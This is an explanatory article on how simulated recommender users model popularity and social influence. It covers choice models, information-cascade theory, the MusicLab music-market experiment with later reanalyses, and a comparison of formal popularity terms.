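# Social influence and popularity effects in simulated recommender users

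## What are simulated users, and why would other people's choices change theirs?

A recommender system is software that selects a few items, such as songs, videos or products, from a large catalogue and shows them to a person. Its policy is the rule that decides what to show, to whom and in what order, and a slate is the set of items shown at one time. A simulated user is a program that stands in for the person by receiving a slate and returning a response, usually a choice of one item or none. Researchers and companies use simulated users to train policies and to test them before real people see the results. Many of these programs are more likely to choose an item when others have already chosen it. People often do this too, for several different reasons, but a simulated user normally reproduces the behaviour without representing the reason for it.

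### Why simulate people at all

*User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (Balog and Zhai, 2024) describes the drawbacks of each alternative to simulation. A fixed data set of past behaviour gives repeatable results, but it cannot show what a person would have done with a different slate of recommendations. Studies with recruited participants capture real interactions, but they are expensive and cannot be repeated exactly because the participants learn as they go. A live A/B test shows two versions of a company's system to different groups of customers and compares what they do. This measures actual use, but customers who get a bad version have a worse experience, which *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation* (2026) also gives as a reason to simulate.

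Simulation matters even more for reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. After each step the policy receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts the policy to collect more reward over time. In *RECSIM*, a paper describing a simulation platform from Google, Ie, Hsu and colleagues (2019) point out that logs from a recommender built for immediate clicks are a poor guide to the effects of a policy that plans further ahead. They wanted a controlled environment for comparing algorithms, and did not expect anyone to deploy a policy learned in it.

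Later work has moved closer to live systems, often using a language model to simulate each user. In *SimUSER*, Bougie and Watanabe (2025) gave such users a memory and personas drawn from historical data. They then tuned a recommender on the results of simulated A/B tests and reported better engagement from real people. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) checks language-model users against the outcomes of 55 real A/B tests in food recommendation. According to *SR-Agent* (2026), developers now use such simulators for training as well as evaluation, though the simulators can still deviate systematically from human behaviour.

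Simulated users built to test a recommender need not resemble real people. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (Yao, Halpern and colleagues, 2020) uses deliberately crude users, including one that always takes the top item, to see how a recommender reacts to extreme behaviour. But if a policy is trained on a user that favours popular items, that preference becomes an assumption about people, and training will push the policy to exploit it even if it is false.

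### One cycle of a simulation

A run of RECSIM starts when the simulator draws a user with certain interests and collects the items available for recommendation. It passes the policy those items and whatever a real recommender could observe about the user. The policy returns a slate of items to show. The user's response then comes from a choice model, which gives the probability of each choice from the items shown. Finally, the user's state changes (interest in a topic may grow, a time budget may shrink), and the policy receives the response, which it can learn from.

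In that original design, users do not affect one another, a simplification that Ie and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. For popularity to affect choices, the simulator must also add one to the chosen item's count before the next user arrives. *Ranking with Popularity Bias* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2023) uses this kind of loop. At each step, a new user sees a slate of items and picks at most one, and all earlier picks influence that decision.

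The developer also has to decide who sees the record of other users' choices. In RECSIM, a developer can show statistics about other users' engagement to the recommendation policy while hiding them from the user. That user could not follow other people's choices directly, but the policy could still steer them towards what others chose.

### From utilities to choices

Most choice models start from a utility, a number for how attractive an option is to this user at the moment of choosing. The commonest rule takes the exponential of each utility and divides it by the total. Economists know it as the multinomial logit and machine-learning researchers as the softmax. Because people often choose nothing, Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, add to every slate a "null item" that stands for no choice. If the null item has utility 0, its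 exponential is 1, and the chance of choosing item i from a slate of k items is:

P(i) = exp(uᵢ) / (1 + exp(u₁) + exp(u₂) + … + exp(uₖ))

Take three items, A, B and C, with utilities 1, 0 and 0.

| Option | Utility | Exponential | Chance of choice | Chance if B's utility rises to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2.72 | 47.5% | 36.6% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 17.5% | 36.6% |
| C | 0 | 1 | 17.5% | 13.4% |
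| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 17.5% | 13.4% |

The simulated user is about 2.7 times as likely to choose A as B, but does not choose A every time. The randomness represents what the recommender does not know about the user's intent or situation.

The last column shows the effect of a popularity term, whatever its exact formula. If B gets a bonus of 1 because many others have chosen it, it becomes as likely to be chosen as A. B's extra share comes from A, C and the option of choosing nothing, so the chance of any click rises from 82.5 to 86.6 percent. For a policy that earns one point of reward per click, average reward would rise by the same amount, although no item has improved.

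Utility in this sense drives the user's choice, but it need not measure what the user gets out of the item afterwards. In an example from *RecSim NG* (2021), a successor to RECSIM, an item's quality does not directly affect the choice, because the user observes it only after consuming the item. Tennenholtz and colleagues call the score that drives the choice "disposition" and reserve "utility" for the benefit. In their model, disposition is the sum of three numbers, for the item's quality, its popularity and its rank on the slate.

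The rank number represents position bias, the tendency to choose items because of where they appear on the page. In another model of this bias, which search researchers call a cascade model, the user reads down the list and stops at the first item that appeals. If three equally attractive items each have a 30 percent chance of a click once the user looks at them, the first gets clicks from 30 percent of users, the second from 21 percent and the third from about 15 percent. This model is unrelated to the information cascades of economics, which are discussed later.

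### Three reasons to follow others

Tennenholtz and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a person might favour popular items. The first is information, since nobody can fully judge a video before watching it and a high view count is a noisy sign that it is good. The second is shared consumption, since a song or a film may be worth more to someone who can talk about it with friends. People may also simply notice popular items more. A "top five" label makes a dish stand out on a long menu, and some diners might order it for that reason alone.

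In *Observational Learning*, Cai, Chen and Fang (2007) report a field experiment at a Beijing restaurant chain with about 60 hot dishes on its menu. They wanted to separate the effect of learning what other diners chose from the effect of having a dish brought to one's attention. Some tables got a plaque naming the previous week's five best-selling dishes. Tables at other branches got a plaque naming five "sample dishes", which included the top three sellers without identifying them. Control tables got no plaque. At the control tables in the ranking branches, a top-five dish had roughly a 16 percent chance of appearing on a given bill, and the ranking plaque raised that by about 2 percentage points. The published version, Cai, Chen and Fang (2009), puts the increase in demand at 13 to 20 percent. The sample-dish plaque had no significant effect.

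So attention alone had little effect in that restaurant. But I would hesitate to apply this result to a recommender, where popular items often sit at the top of the page and position bias adds to any effect of the count.

 

The experiment did not test for shared enjoyment. Cai and colleagues argue that shared enjoyment hardly applies to dishes that strangers ordered a week earlier, and that it probably matters more for music, as in the MusicLab experiment on song downloads.

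Whether users benefit from following others depends on why they do it. Suppose the utilities in the table, 1, 0 and 0, are the items' true values to the user. Without the bonus for B, the average benefit per visit is 0.475. If B's popularity is misleading or merely catches the eye, the benefit drops to 0.366 because the user chooses A less often. If the user enjoys sharing B with other people, and that enjoyment is worth the full bonus, the benefit rises to 0.731. The clicks are identical in both cases, so a simulator that records only clicks cannot show whether a policy has raised or lowered the benefit to users.

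Information about other people's choices can help the user if B is better than it looks and many people have found that out for themselves, because the bonus then corrects a bad first guess. Diners in Beijing reported a better meal when they had seen the ranking but not when they had seen the sample dishes, as one would expect if they learned something useful from the ranking. Shared enjoyment depends on the other people being there, so an inflated count adds nobody for the user to talk to. A label that catches the user's attention helps only if the item happens to be good.

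Tennenholtz and colleagues conclude that a recommendation policy that ignores how popularity affects choices does significant harm when users benefit only from quality, but may do reasonably well when most of their benefit comes from popularity itself.

### How a rational crowd goes wrong

Two papers from 1992 showed that even people who reason well can go wrong when they use other people's choices as information.

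In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) describes 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51 percent chance of being the better one. Each person also has an equally reliable private signal, and 99 of the 100 signals favour B. The one person whose signal favours A arrives first and chooses A. The second person sees this choice, which cancels out her own signal, so she falls back on the 51 percent and also chooses A. She would have chosen A whatever her signal was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was. All 100 people eat at A, although their signals taken together make it practically certain that B is better. If the second person had followed her own signal, the third person and everyone after would have chosen B.

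Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, get a similar result without the initial tilt towards one option. Suppose an item is equally likely to be good or bad, and each person's private signal is right 70 percent of the time. Ann gets a favourable signal and adopts the item. Bob sees her adopt it and does the same. Either his signal was also favourable, or it was unfavourable and cancelled hers, so he tossed a coin. Carol then gets an unfavourable signal.

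The probability of two adoptions in a row is 0.595 if the item is good and 0.195 if it is bad. The probability of Carol's unfavourable signal is 0.3 if the item is good and 0.7 if it is bad. Multiplying these gives about 0.179 for a good item and 0.137 for a bad one, so there is a 57 percent chance that the item is good. Carol should therefore ignore her own signal and adopt. Everyone after her can work out that she would have adopted whatever her signal was, so they learn nothing from her choice and do the same. This is an information cascade, in which people's choices no longer depend on what they privately know.

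If each signal is correct with probability p, the chance that the crowd eventually settles on the right action is p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²)). When p is 70 percent, that chance is about 75 percent, slightly better than the 70 percent each person would manage alone. The crowd is still wrong about a quarter of the time, however large it grows. If people could see one another's signals instead of only their actions, a large crowd would almost certainly get it right.

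Whether cascades form depends on how coarse the actions are. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) explain in their review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, that when people can vary an action continuously with their beliefs, each action usually reveals a little private information and cascades do not form. A click is about as coarse as an action can be. Ratings or viewing times could reveal more, if later users can see them.

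A cascade is also easy to break, because it rests on little more evidence than one person holds. A single new piece of public information, no better than Carol's own signal, can be enough to make people think for themselves again. The 1992 paper contrasts cascades with crowds that form because people benefit from doing the same thing or like to conform, and that become harder to shift as they grow.

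Simple popularity terms don't capture this difference. In the model of Tennenholtz and colleagues, the popularity part of a user's disposition grows with each selection of the item until it reaches a ceiling, whereas people who choose after Carol would give the thousandth adoption no weight if they reason as the theory supposes.

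## What did the MusicLab experiment find?

Cascade theory implies that a crowd can settle on the wrong option because of who happened to choose first. Sales figures from a real market cannot confirm this, because its history happens only once. Eight publishers rejected the first Harry Potter book before it sold millions of copies, and nobody can rerun those years to see whether it would succeed again. Salganik, Dodds and Watts avoided this problem in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006) by building a small music market and running it many times with different people.

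### The design

MusicLab was an online music market that offered 48 songs by unknown bands. Most of its 14,341 visitors came from an American website for teenagers. Visitors chose a song from a menu of band names and song titles, rated it from one to five stars while it played, and could then download it before returning to the menu.

The researchers tried to make sure that nobody already knew the music. According to their *Supporting Online Material for Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability* (2006), two experts in popular music recognised none of the bands. The researchers also asked visitors about three similar bands left out of the market and an invented one, Peter on Fire. About 14 percent said they had heard of Peter on Fire, about the same as for the real bands.

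The website assigned each visitor at random to one of nine worlds. In the independent world, visitors saw nothing about what others had done. In each of the eight influence worlds, they saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero. Each influence world had about 700 visitors, and the independent world had about 1,400.

Salganik and colleagues ran this design twice with different menus, which I'll call the grid and list experiments. The grid experiment had 7,149 people and showed the songs in three columns, in a new random order for each visitor. The list experiment had 7,192 people and showed the songs in a single column. Its influence worlds sorted the songs by downloads, with the most-downloaded at the top, while its independent world kept a random order. Sorting by downloads is a simple recommendation policy, although it treats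 every visitor alike.

The average visitor played nearly four songs, but the median visitor played one and downloaded none, so the final standings in an influence world are based on roughly 800 to 1,000 downloads.

### Measuring inequality and unpredictability

A song's success in a world is its market share, the fraction of that world's downloads that went to it. To measure inequality, the researchers used the Gini coefficient, which economists also use for incomes. With S songs, and mᵢ for the share of song i, it is:

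G = (sum of |mᵢ − mⱼ| over all i and j) / 2S

The result is 0 if all songs do equally well, and approaches 1 if a single song takes everything in a large market.

A song's unpredictability is the absolute difference in its share between two worlds, averaged over all pairs of worlds (eight worlds make 28 pairs). The unpredictability of the market is the average of this figure over all songs.

Here is a toy market with three songs and two worlds.

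| Song | Share in world 1 | Share in world 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

In world 1, the gaps between songs are 0.3 (A and B), 0.5 (A and C) and 0.2 (B and C), which add up to 1. The formula counts each gap twice, once in each direction, so the sum is 2 and the Gini coefficient is 2/6, or 0.33. World 2 has the same three shares in a different order, so its Gini coefficient is also 0.33. Unpredictability is (0.3 + 0.3 + 0)/3, or 0.2. If each song had kept its world 1 share in world 2, inequality would still be 0.33 but unpredictability would be zero, so a market can have big hits even when luck doesn't decide which songs they are.

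Two groups of people will differ a little by chance, even if nobody influences anybody. To measure this difference, the researchers randomly split the independent world into two halves of about 700 people, compared the halves, and repeated this 1,000 times. They had made the independent world twice as large as the others for this purpose.

### More unequal and harder to predict

Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, who later fitted a model to the data, give these values for the original experiments:

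| Experiment | Inequality, independent | Inequality, influence | Unpredictability, independent | Unpredictability, influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, random order | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.008 |
| List, sorted by downloads | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.004 | 0.0127 |

The unpredictability figures look small because the average song's share of downloads is about 0.021. Multiplying them by 24, half the number of songs, gives the fraction of downloads that would have to move to other songs to make one world's results match another's. In the list experiment, this fraction is about 30 percent for the influence worlds and 10 percent for two halves of the independent world. In the grid experiment, the figures are 19 and 12 percent.

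All sixteen influence worlds were more unequal than the independent world of the same experiment. In *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, Salganik and Watts (2009) report that the Gini coefficients ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 in the grid and from 0.45 to 0.56 in the list, a gap they compare to the difference in income inequality between France and Nigeria. Unpredictability also rose by about 50 percent from grid to list, but this result is less certain because its p-value of about 0.06 narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance.

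The same paper shows how individual visitors' choices produced this result. In the influence worlds of the grid experiment, a visitor had about a 20 percent chance of playing the song that was currently most popular and a 7 percent chance of playing one of average popularity. In the list experiment, those chances were almost 50 percent and about 5 percent.

### How far quality limited success

Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its market share in the independent world. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could have almost any result. In the grid experiment, for example, visitors downloaded "This Upcoming Winter", by Ember Sky, 10 times in one influence world and 40 times in another (Salganik 2008, *Data from Success and Failure in Cultural Markets*). They downloaded it 44 times in the independent world, equivalent to 22 in a world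 of normal size. Much of the difference between the two influence worlds arose before visitors heard the song, since they played it 48 times in the first and 124 times in the second.

Independent market share combines a song's appeal, the chance that someone tries it on its title alone, with its quality in a narrower sense, the chance that someone who has tried it downloads it. Krumme and colleagues found almost no relation between the two across the 48 songs in the list experiment's independent world. So a song could rank as one of the "best" partly because it had an attractive title.

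Salganik and Watts tested how much these independent shares would help in predicting the final shares in the influence worlds of the list experiment. A forecaster who knows nothing and guesses that every song will get an equal share has a total error of 0.77 across all songs, on a scale where the worst possible forecast scores 2. Using the independent shares instead lowers the error to 0.65, an improvement of only 16 percent.

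Averaging over many worlds removes much of the luck. The songs' average rankings across the eight influence worlds were nearly the same in the grid and list experiments, with a correlation of 0.93. But a record company, or a recommender that learns from download counts, has data from only one world.

Salganik and colleagues say the outcome resembled an information cascade but was not identical to one. MusicLab visitors had to play a song before they could download it, so the download counts, unlike the choices in a cascade, could keep reflecting what people thought of the music.

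### A different crowd

Because teenagers may be unusually ready to follow one another, Salganik and Watts repeated the list experiment with 2,930 people, recruited mainly by emailing participants in an earlier, unrelated study. This time they used two influence worlds and one independent world. The new participants were more international and older. According to Salganik's data documentation, 63 percent were 25 or over, compared with 10 percent in the original list experiment. They also played twice as many songs and liked them less.

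They still followed the counts. Inequality in the influence worlds was about as high as before, but inequality in the independent world was higher than before (0.27 against 0.19 by these authors' calculation). Unpredictability was again greater with counts than without, but lower than among the teenagers. Salganik and Watts suspect it was lower because people who play more songs are less likely to miss a good one. There were only two influence worlds, so the estimate of unpredictability comes from a single pair.

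The most popular songs differed between populations. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, finished in the bottom half in six of the eight influence worlds of the original list experiment, but came fifth and sixth in the two new ones. Results from an influence world in one population were almost useless for predicting results in the other, reducing the error by 2 percent in one direction and increasing it by 3 percent in the other.

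### Was it the counts or the position?

The list experiment produced the most striking numbers, but they are hard to interpret because its influence worlds both showed visitors the download counts and put the most-downloaded songs at the top of the page. Krumme and colleagues found position bias even in the independent world, which had a random order and no counts. A song that took an early lead would therefore have gained from its position even if the website had hidden the counts, and MusicLab had no world that sorted songs by downloads without showing the counts.

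The grid experiment does not have this problem, because every visitor to every world got a random order. Its increases in inequality (from 0.25 to 0.35) and unpredictability (from 0.005 to 0.008) are MusicLab's best estimates of the effect of the counts alone. Subtracting them from the list results would not isolate the effect of position, because the layout and the visitors both changed between the experiments. Visitors were 36 percent female in the grid experiment and 74 percent in the list experiment, though Salganik and colleagues doubt that the change in visitors made much difference.

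In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the human data for comparison with language models. They found a strong position bias and concluded that the counts may influence people substantially less than the raw results suggest.

A developer might use MusicLab to set the strength of the popularity term in a model like that of Tennenholtz and colleagues. If the developer made that term strong enough to produce an inequality of 0.51 by itself and then added position bias, the simulation would include the effect of position twice. A policy trained on the simulated users would then overestimate the effect of a high count.

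Hogg and Lerman (2014), in *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, set out to measure the two effects separately. They showed 100 science stories to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and asked them to vote for the ones they would recommend. One group saw the stories in random order without vote counts. Hogg and Lerman used this group to estimate how likely people were to look at each position on the page, and how likely they were to vote for each story once they had looked at it. If 20 percent of people look at position 30, and 10 percent of those who see a certain story vote for it, then 2 percent of people should vote for that story at position 30. Other groups saw the vote counts, and the difference between their votes and the expected votes measures the effect of the counts.

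Stories with the highest counts received about twice as many votes, relative to expectation, as stories with the lowest. The corresponding ratio between the top and bottom quarters was about 3 for a story's content and 4 for its position. Hogg and Lerman summarise this as social signals mattering about half as much as position or content. The figure is rough because high counts were rare. Workers were shown a story with a count about 81,000 times, and only 165 of those counts were in the top quarter of the range.

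The counts also affected what people thought of a story after opening it. Workers voted for 50 percent of the stories they opened without counts and 66 percent with them. Krumme and colleagues argue that in MusicLab, by contrast, the counts influenced which songs people tried but not whether they then downloaded them. Salganik's totals for the original experiments are roughly consistent with this. In the list experiment, 40 percent of plays led to a download in the influence worlds and 39 percent in the independent world. The gap was wider in the 2005 repeat, at 19 percent with influence and 14 percent without, perhaps because the counts led people to better songs. The tasks also differed, since MusicLab visitors were choosing music for themselves and the Turk workers were recommending stories to others.

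Hogg and Lerman confirmed that counts increase inequality, but found no significant effect on how consistent results were between runs. They had only two runs of each condition, so they could easily have missed such an effect.

Two later experiments also varied the order. For *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2017), Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues showed ten science stories to 1,621 people. When a popularity bar accompanied each story, sorting by popularity made the results significantly less predictable than sorting by the share of readers who recommended a story after opening it. They conclude that unpredictability comes from how a site uses social influence and is not inherent in social influence itself. But they calculated the ranking by share of recommendations from all the worlds together, so every world had the same order at any given moment,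 which alone would make the worlds more alike.

Epstein, Groh and colleagues (2021), in *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends*, came closer to creating the world that MusicLab lacked. Their 549 participants voted for AI-generated pictures of imaginary animals, shown either in a list or in a cloud. The list was sorted by votes whether or not people could see the vote counts. Showing the counts raised both inequality and unpredictability, and the pattern was similar in the two layouts. However, the site also enlarged the popular pictures whenever it showed the counts, so some of the effect may come from their size. Each world also had only about 34 voters.

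The evidence from these experiments that counts alone make success more unequal is stronger than the evidence that they make it less predictable.

### What the market left out

Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be much stronger outside their experiment. Their market had no advertising, critics or media coverage, and visitors could take part only once and could not share opinions. It also had only 48 songs, far fewer than any real catalogue. The researchers conjectured that more songs would have increased both inequality and unpredictability, because people need a shortcut more when they cannot try everything.

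A small laboratory study by Antenore and colleagues fits this idea. It used only ten songs and found no effect of social influence. Epstein and colleagues attribute this to participants having time to try every song.

The effect of letting people know who had downloaded a song is harder to guess. Salganik and colleagues thought that visitors might follow people like themselves more readily than an anonymous download count. Depending on who those people were, this could strengthen or weaken the most popular songs' lead.

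## How is popularity written into a simulated user's choice?

MusicLab showed how a crowd behaves when people can see each other's choices, but a simulation needs a rule that turns a song's download count into each user's probability of choosing it. Researchers have written this rule in several ways. Two of their models reproduce MusicLab's inequality and unpredictability about equally well but make different predictions about whether influence increases total downloads.

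### Trying a song, then downloading it

Krumme and colleagues derived their rule from the MusicLab data, and later papers call it the MusicLab model. It splits a choice into two steps. A visitor first picks a song to try, and then decides whether to download it. The chance that song i is the next one to get a play is:

P(try i) = Vᵢ(αAᵢ + Dᵢ) / (sum of Vⱼ(αAⱼ + Dⱼ) over all songs j)

Dᵢ is the number of downloads the song has so far in that world. Aᵢ is its appeal, measured as its share of all plays in the independent world, so the appeals of the 48 songs add up to 1. Vᵢ is the visibility of its current position on the page, which represents position bias. α is the same for every song and sets how much weight appeal gets relative to downloads.

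After the visitor plays the song, the chance that they download it equals the song's quality, which is the fraction of plays that led to a download in the independent world. The download count does not affect this chance. If the visitor downloads the song, its count rises by one before the next play.

The appeals add up to 1, so α acts as a number of imaginary downloads divided among the songs in proportion to their appeal before any user arrives. Real downloads take longer to outweigh a larger number of imaginary ones, so a larger α means weaker social influence. The best-fitting value of α was 900 for the grid experiment and 200 for the list experiment.

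If every song has an appeal of 1/48 and an equally visible position, each starts with a weight of 18.75 when α is 900. Twenty downloads raise a song's weight to 38.75, making it about 2.1 times as likely to get a play as a song with none. When α is 200, the starting weight is 4.17, and 20 downloads make a song about 5.8 times as likely to get a play. By the end of a typical world, after about 1,000 downloads, real downloads account for 53 percent of the total weight in the grid (α = 900) and 83 percent in the list (α = 200).

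Krumme and colleagues simulated eight worlds for each experiment and chose the α that came closest to the real results.

| Measure in the influence worlds | MusicLab | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality, grid | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Unpredictability, grid | 0.008 | 0.0072 |
| Inequality, list | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Unpredictability, list | 0.0127 | 0.012 |

This is a close match for a model with one adjustable number, at least in the list experiment. In the grid experiment, the simulated worlds are too unequal and slightly too predictable. A different α would not correct both errors, because stronger influence normally raises both inequality and unpredictability. The test is fairly weak, since the researchers chose α to match these same figures.

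The difference between 900 and 200 is hard to interpret. Krumme and colleagues suggest that people use the counts differently when they can see every song at once instead of scrolling down a long list. Position may also account for some of the difference. The visibility figures come from the independent worlds, where the order was random, but people may pay extra attention to the top of a list when they can see that it runs from most to least downloaded. In this formula, only a lower α can represent that extra attention.

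Researchers have since used the model to do more than describe the experiment. *The Benefits of Social Influence in Optimized Cultural Markets*, for example, uses it to compare ranking policies, and calls it accurate enough to reproduce the experiment's conclusions. Comparing policies is harder than reproducing the experiment, because the model must also predict choices correctly for song orders that MusicLab never showed anyone.

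### Attention or utility?

A popularity count can change which items a person looks into (attention) or how much the person wants an item after looking (utility). The MusicLab model allows only the effect on attention.

Krumme and colleagues left the count out of the second step because they concluded that it had no effect there. They based this on finding no relation between appeal and quality in the independent world, where nobody saw any counts. That finding shows that a song's title is a poor guide to the song, but it doesn't show how a count affects someone who has just listened to it.

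Hendricks, Sorensen and Wiseman, in *Observational Learning and Demand for Search Goods*, provide a better test, using the worlds that did show counts. They checked whether the fraction of earlier visitors who had downloaded a song predicted what each visitor did, after allowing for the song's results in the independent world. In the list experiment, when that fraction was 10 percentage points higher, visitors were about 11 points more likely to play the song, but those who played it were about 2 points less likely to download it.

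They attribute the fall to a change in who was listening. Without counts, people mostly play songs whose titles attract them, and an attractive title is some sign that they will like the song. A high count also draws in people who would have skipped the song based on its title, and they are less likely to enjoy it.

This effect could hide a modest tendency to like a song more when others have downloaded it, which makes the test less decisive. In the grid experiment, the same 10-point difference went with a rise of about 1.5 points in the chance of a download. That could easily be chance, since the margin of error runs from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 4. So the MusicLab data rule out a large effect on downloading, but not a small one.

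Experiments on voting suggest the opposite. As the previous section described, Hogg and Lerman found that workers were more likely to vote for a story they had opened if they could see the counts. Workers also voted for more of the stories they opened when the count was above the median (75 percent) than when it was below (65 percent).

The researchers also compared each story with and without counts, to check that the counts were not just steering people to better stories. This comparison does not rule out a difference between readers. Workers who opened at least one story opened 2.5 on average with counts and 4.3 without, so those who opened a given story when counts were shown may have been the ones most interested in it.

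*A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes a much larger experiment, in which Muchnik and colleagues randomly assigned more than 100,000 website comments to different treatments. Comments that started with a false up-vote were more likely to receive further up-votes. Because a vote is a judgement, this looks like influence on utility. But the comments with false votes also attracted more votes overall, which suggests that attention played a part.

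Differences in the task probably explain much of the disagreement. People choosing a song for themselves have little reason to defer to strangers once they have heard it, whereas people recommending a story have to guess what others will find interesting. Hogg and Lerman draw the same contrast with MusicLab. In a simulation of private listening or viewing, it seems reasonable to let the count affect only what people try, but that would be a poor assumption for likes or ratings.

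### Was the influence informational?

Krumme and colleagues went further and concluded that influence in MusicLab was purely informational, meaning that people treated downloads as a sign of what others liked and felt no pressure to copy them. Hendricks and colleagues make a similar argument with better evidence. If people preferred to consume the same things as others, they should have been more willing to download a popular song after hearing it, but on the whole they were not.

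This counts against a wish to own what other people own, but other motives would fit the data just as well. Someone who wants to know what everybody is listening to, or to be able to talk about it, only has to play the song. Someone else may play a song because its number is the biggest and catches their eye, without concluding anything about its quality. These people would play popular songs more often without being more likely to download them.

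Popularity can influence utility by giving users information, not only through conformity. For example, a reader who is unsure whether a science story is important could sensibly take 50 votes as evidence that it is.

Salganik and Watts acknowledge that learning from others and wanting to coordinate with them are difficult to tell apart in practice. They add that the distinction may not matter for understanding collective behaviour, because both lead people to imitate. This is a fair defence of using the MusicLab model to predict downloads. But the benefit to users depends on why they imitate, which the model does not specify.

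### Powers, shares and ceilings

The other main forms differ in how they measure popularity and how fast its effect grows. They are easier to compare by an item's weight, which the choice model divides by the sum of all the weights to get a probability. In a softmax, the weight is the exponential of the utility, so adding a bonus to the utility multiplies the weight.

Maldonado, Van Hentenryck and colleagues (2015), in *Popularity Signals in Trial-Offer Markets with Social Influence and Position Bias*, keep the two steps of the MusicLab model but replace αA + D with the item's market share, φ, raised to a power r:

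P(try i) = Vᵢφᵢʳ / (sum of Vⱼφⱼʳ over all items j)

If one item has four times the share of another, its weight is twice as large when r is 0.5, four times as large when r is 1, and 16 times as large when r is 2. Counts give the same probabilities as shares, because every share is a count divided by the same total, which cancels. Users would never try an item with no purchases, so the researchers start each item's count at its appeal.

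They treat r partly as something a website can choose. With r at 0.5, the site would display the square root of the number of purchases. This assumes that people respond to the number on the screen regardless of what it stands for. Visitors who realised that a 10 meant 100 purchases might respond to the 100 rather than the 10.

Another form adds popularity to the utility in a softmax. Maldonado and colleagues describe a version by Ceyhan and colleagues, in which J sets the strength of influence and q is the rest of the item's utility:

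P(choose i) = exp(qᵢ + Jφᵢ) / (sum of exp(qⱼ + Jφⱼ) over all items j)

A share cannot exceed 1, so popularity can never add more than J to an item's utility. The effect also depends on the size of the catalogue. If 10 items have equal shares and one doubles its share, its utility rises by 0.1J. In a catalogue of 1,000 items, the rise is only 0.001J. A value of J that produces strong herding in a small test market may therefore have almost no effect in a realistic one.

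Borghesi and Bouchaud avoid this problem in *Of Songs and Men* by comparing each song's share with the average share. In their model, a person takes a song if its general attractiveness, the person's own taste for it, and its popularity add up to more than a threshold. A song with an average share gets no popularity bonus, and a song with three times the average gets 2J, however many songs there are.

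The developer must also decide whose choices count toward popularity. *Consumers don't play dice, influence of social networks and advertisements* adds a brand's share among the consumer's own peer group to the choice rule, so the simulator must track who influences whom.

Tennenholtz and colleagues put a ceiling on the effect:

disposition = quality + min(accumulated popularity, ceiling) + position

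In the simplest version, each selection of an item adds the same amount. The researchers assume for their analysis that none of the three parts exceeds 1, so popularity can multiply an item's weight by at most e, or about 2.7. If each selection adds 0.05, an item gets the full bonus after 20 selections. In the MusicLab model, by comparison, 200 downloads multiply the weight of a song of average appeal by about 12 in the grid and 49 in the list. In the model with ceilings, the ceilings can differ between users and items. A recommender cannot always distinguish popularity from quality in that model, but it can if users vary enough.

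*Optimizing Expected Profit in a Multinomial Logit Model with Position Bias* (Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues, 2014) models the choice as a single step with an option to buy nothing, but adds a function of the popularity count to an item's weight instead of its utility. Between equally popular items, this shrinks the better item's relative advantage. Suppose two such items would have weights of 4 and 1 without any social signal. If popularity adds 4 to each weight, they become 8 and 5, and the better item's advantage falls from 4 times to 1.6 times. If popularity instead adds the same bonus to each utility, the advantage remains 4 times. The MusicLab model also adds popularity to the weight, so the effect of appeal weakens as downloads build up.

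In this table, "utility" means that popularity affects the final choice directly, whether or not it makes the item more valuable to the user.

| Model | Popularity term | Signal | Stage | Does the effect saturate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krumme and colleagues | D, added to αA in the weight | Count | Attention | No |
| Maldonado and colleagues | φ to the power r, as the weight | Share or count | Attention | No, but growth slows if r is below 1 |
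| Ceyhan and colleagues | Jφ, added to utility | Share | Utility | Bounded at J |
| Borghesi and Bouchaud | J × (share ÷ average share − 1), added to utility | Relative share | Utility | Only when one item has almost the whole market |
| Tennenholtz and colleagues | Accumulated selections up to a ceiling, added to disposition | Count | Utility | Yes, at the ceiling |
| Abeliuk and colleagues (2014) | A function of D, added to the weight | Count | Utility | Depends on the function |

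### Which choices change behaviour most

The number of steps in a simulated user's choice can reverse the effect of a misleading popularity count. Suppose songs A and B look equally appealing, and each visitor plays one of them. Half of those who play A download it, but a tenth of those who play B do. Without counts, 25 percent of visitors download A, 5 percent download B and 70 percent download nothing. Now suppose a misleading count doubles B's weight.

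| | Download A | Download B | Any download |
|---|---|---|---|
| No count | 25% | 5% | 30% |
| Misleading count, two steps | 17% | 7% | 23% |
| Misleading count, one step | 24% | 10% | 33% |

In the two-step model, two-thirds of visitors now play B, and most of them don't like it. In a one-step softmax that starts from the same percentages, B gains mainly from visitors who would have downloaded nothing, because they never hear the song before deciding. The misleading count therefore reduces total downloads in the two-step model but increases them in the one-step model.

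A developer cannot determine which version is right by matching MusicLab's inequality and unpredictability. Borghesi and Bouchaud reproduced both measures without a separate listening step, using a J of about 0.17 for the grid and 0.30 for the list. However, their model also predicts that people will download more songs as influence increases from these low levels, which they note did not happen in MusicLab.

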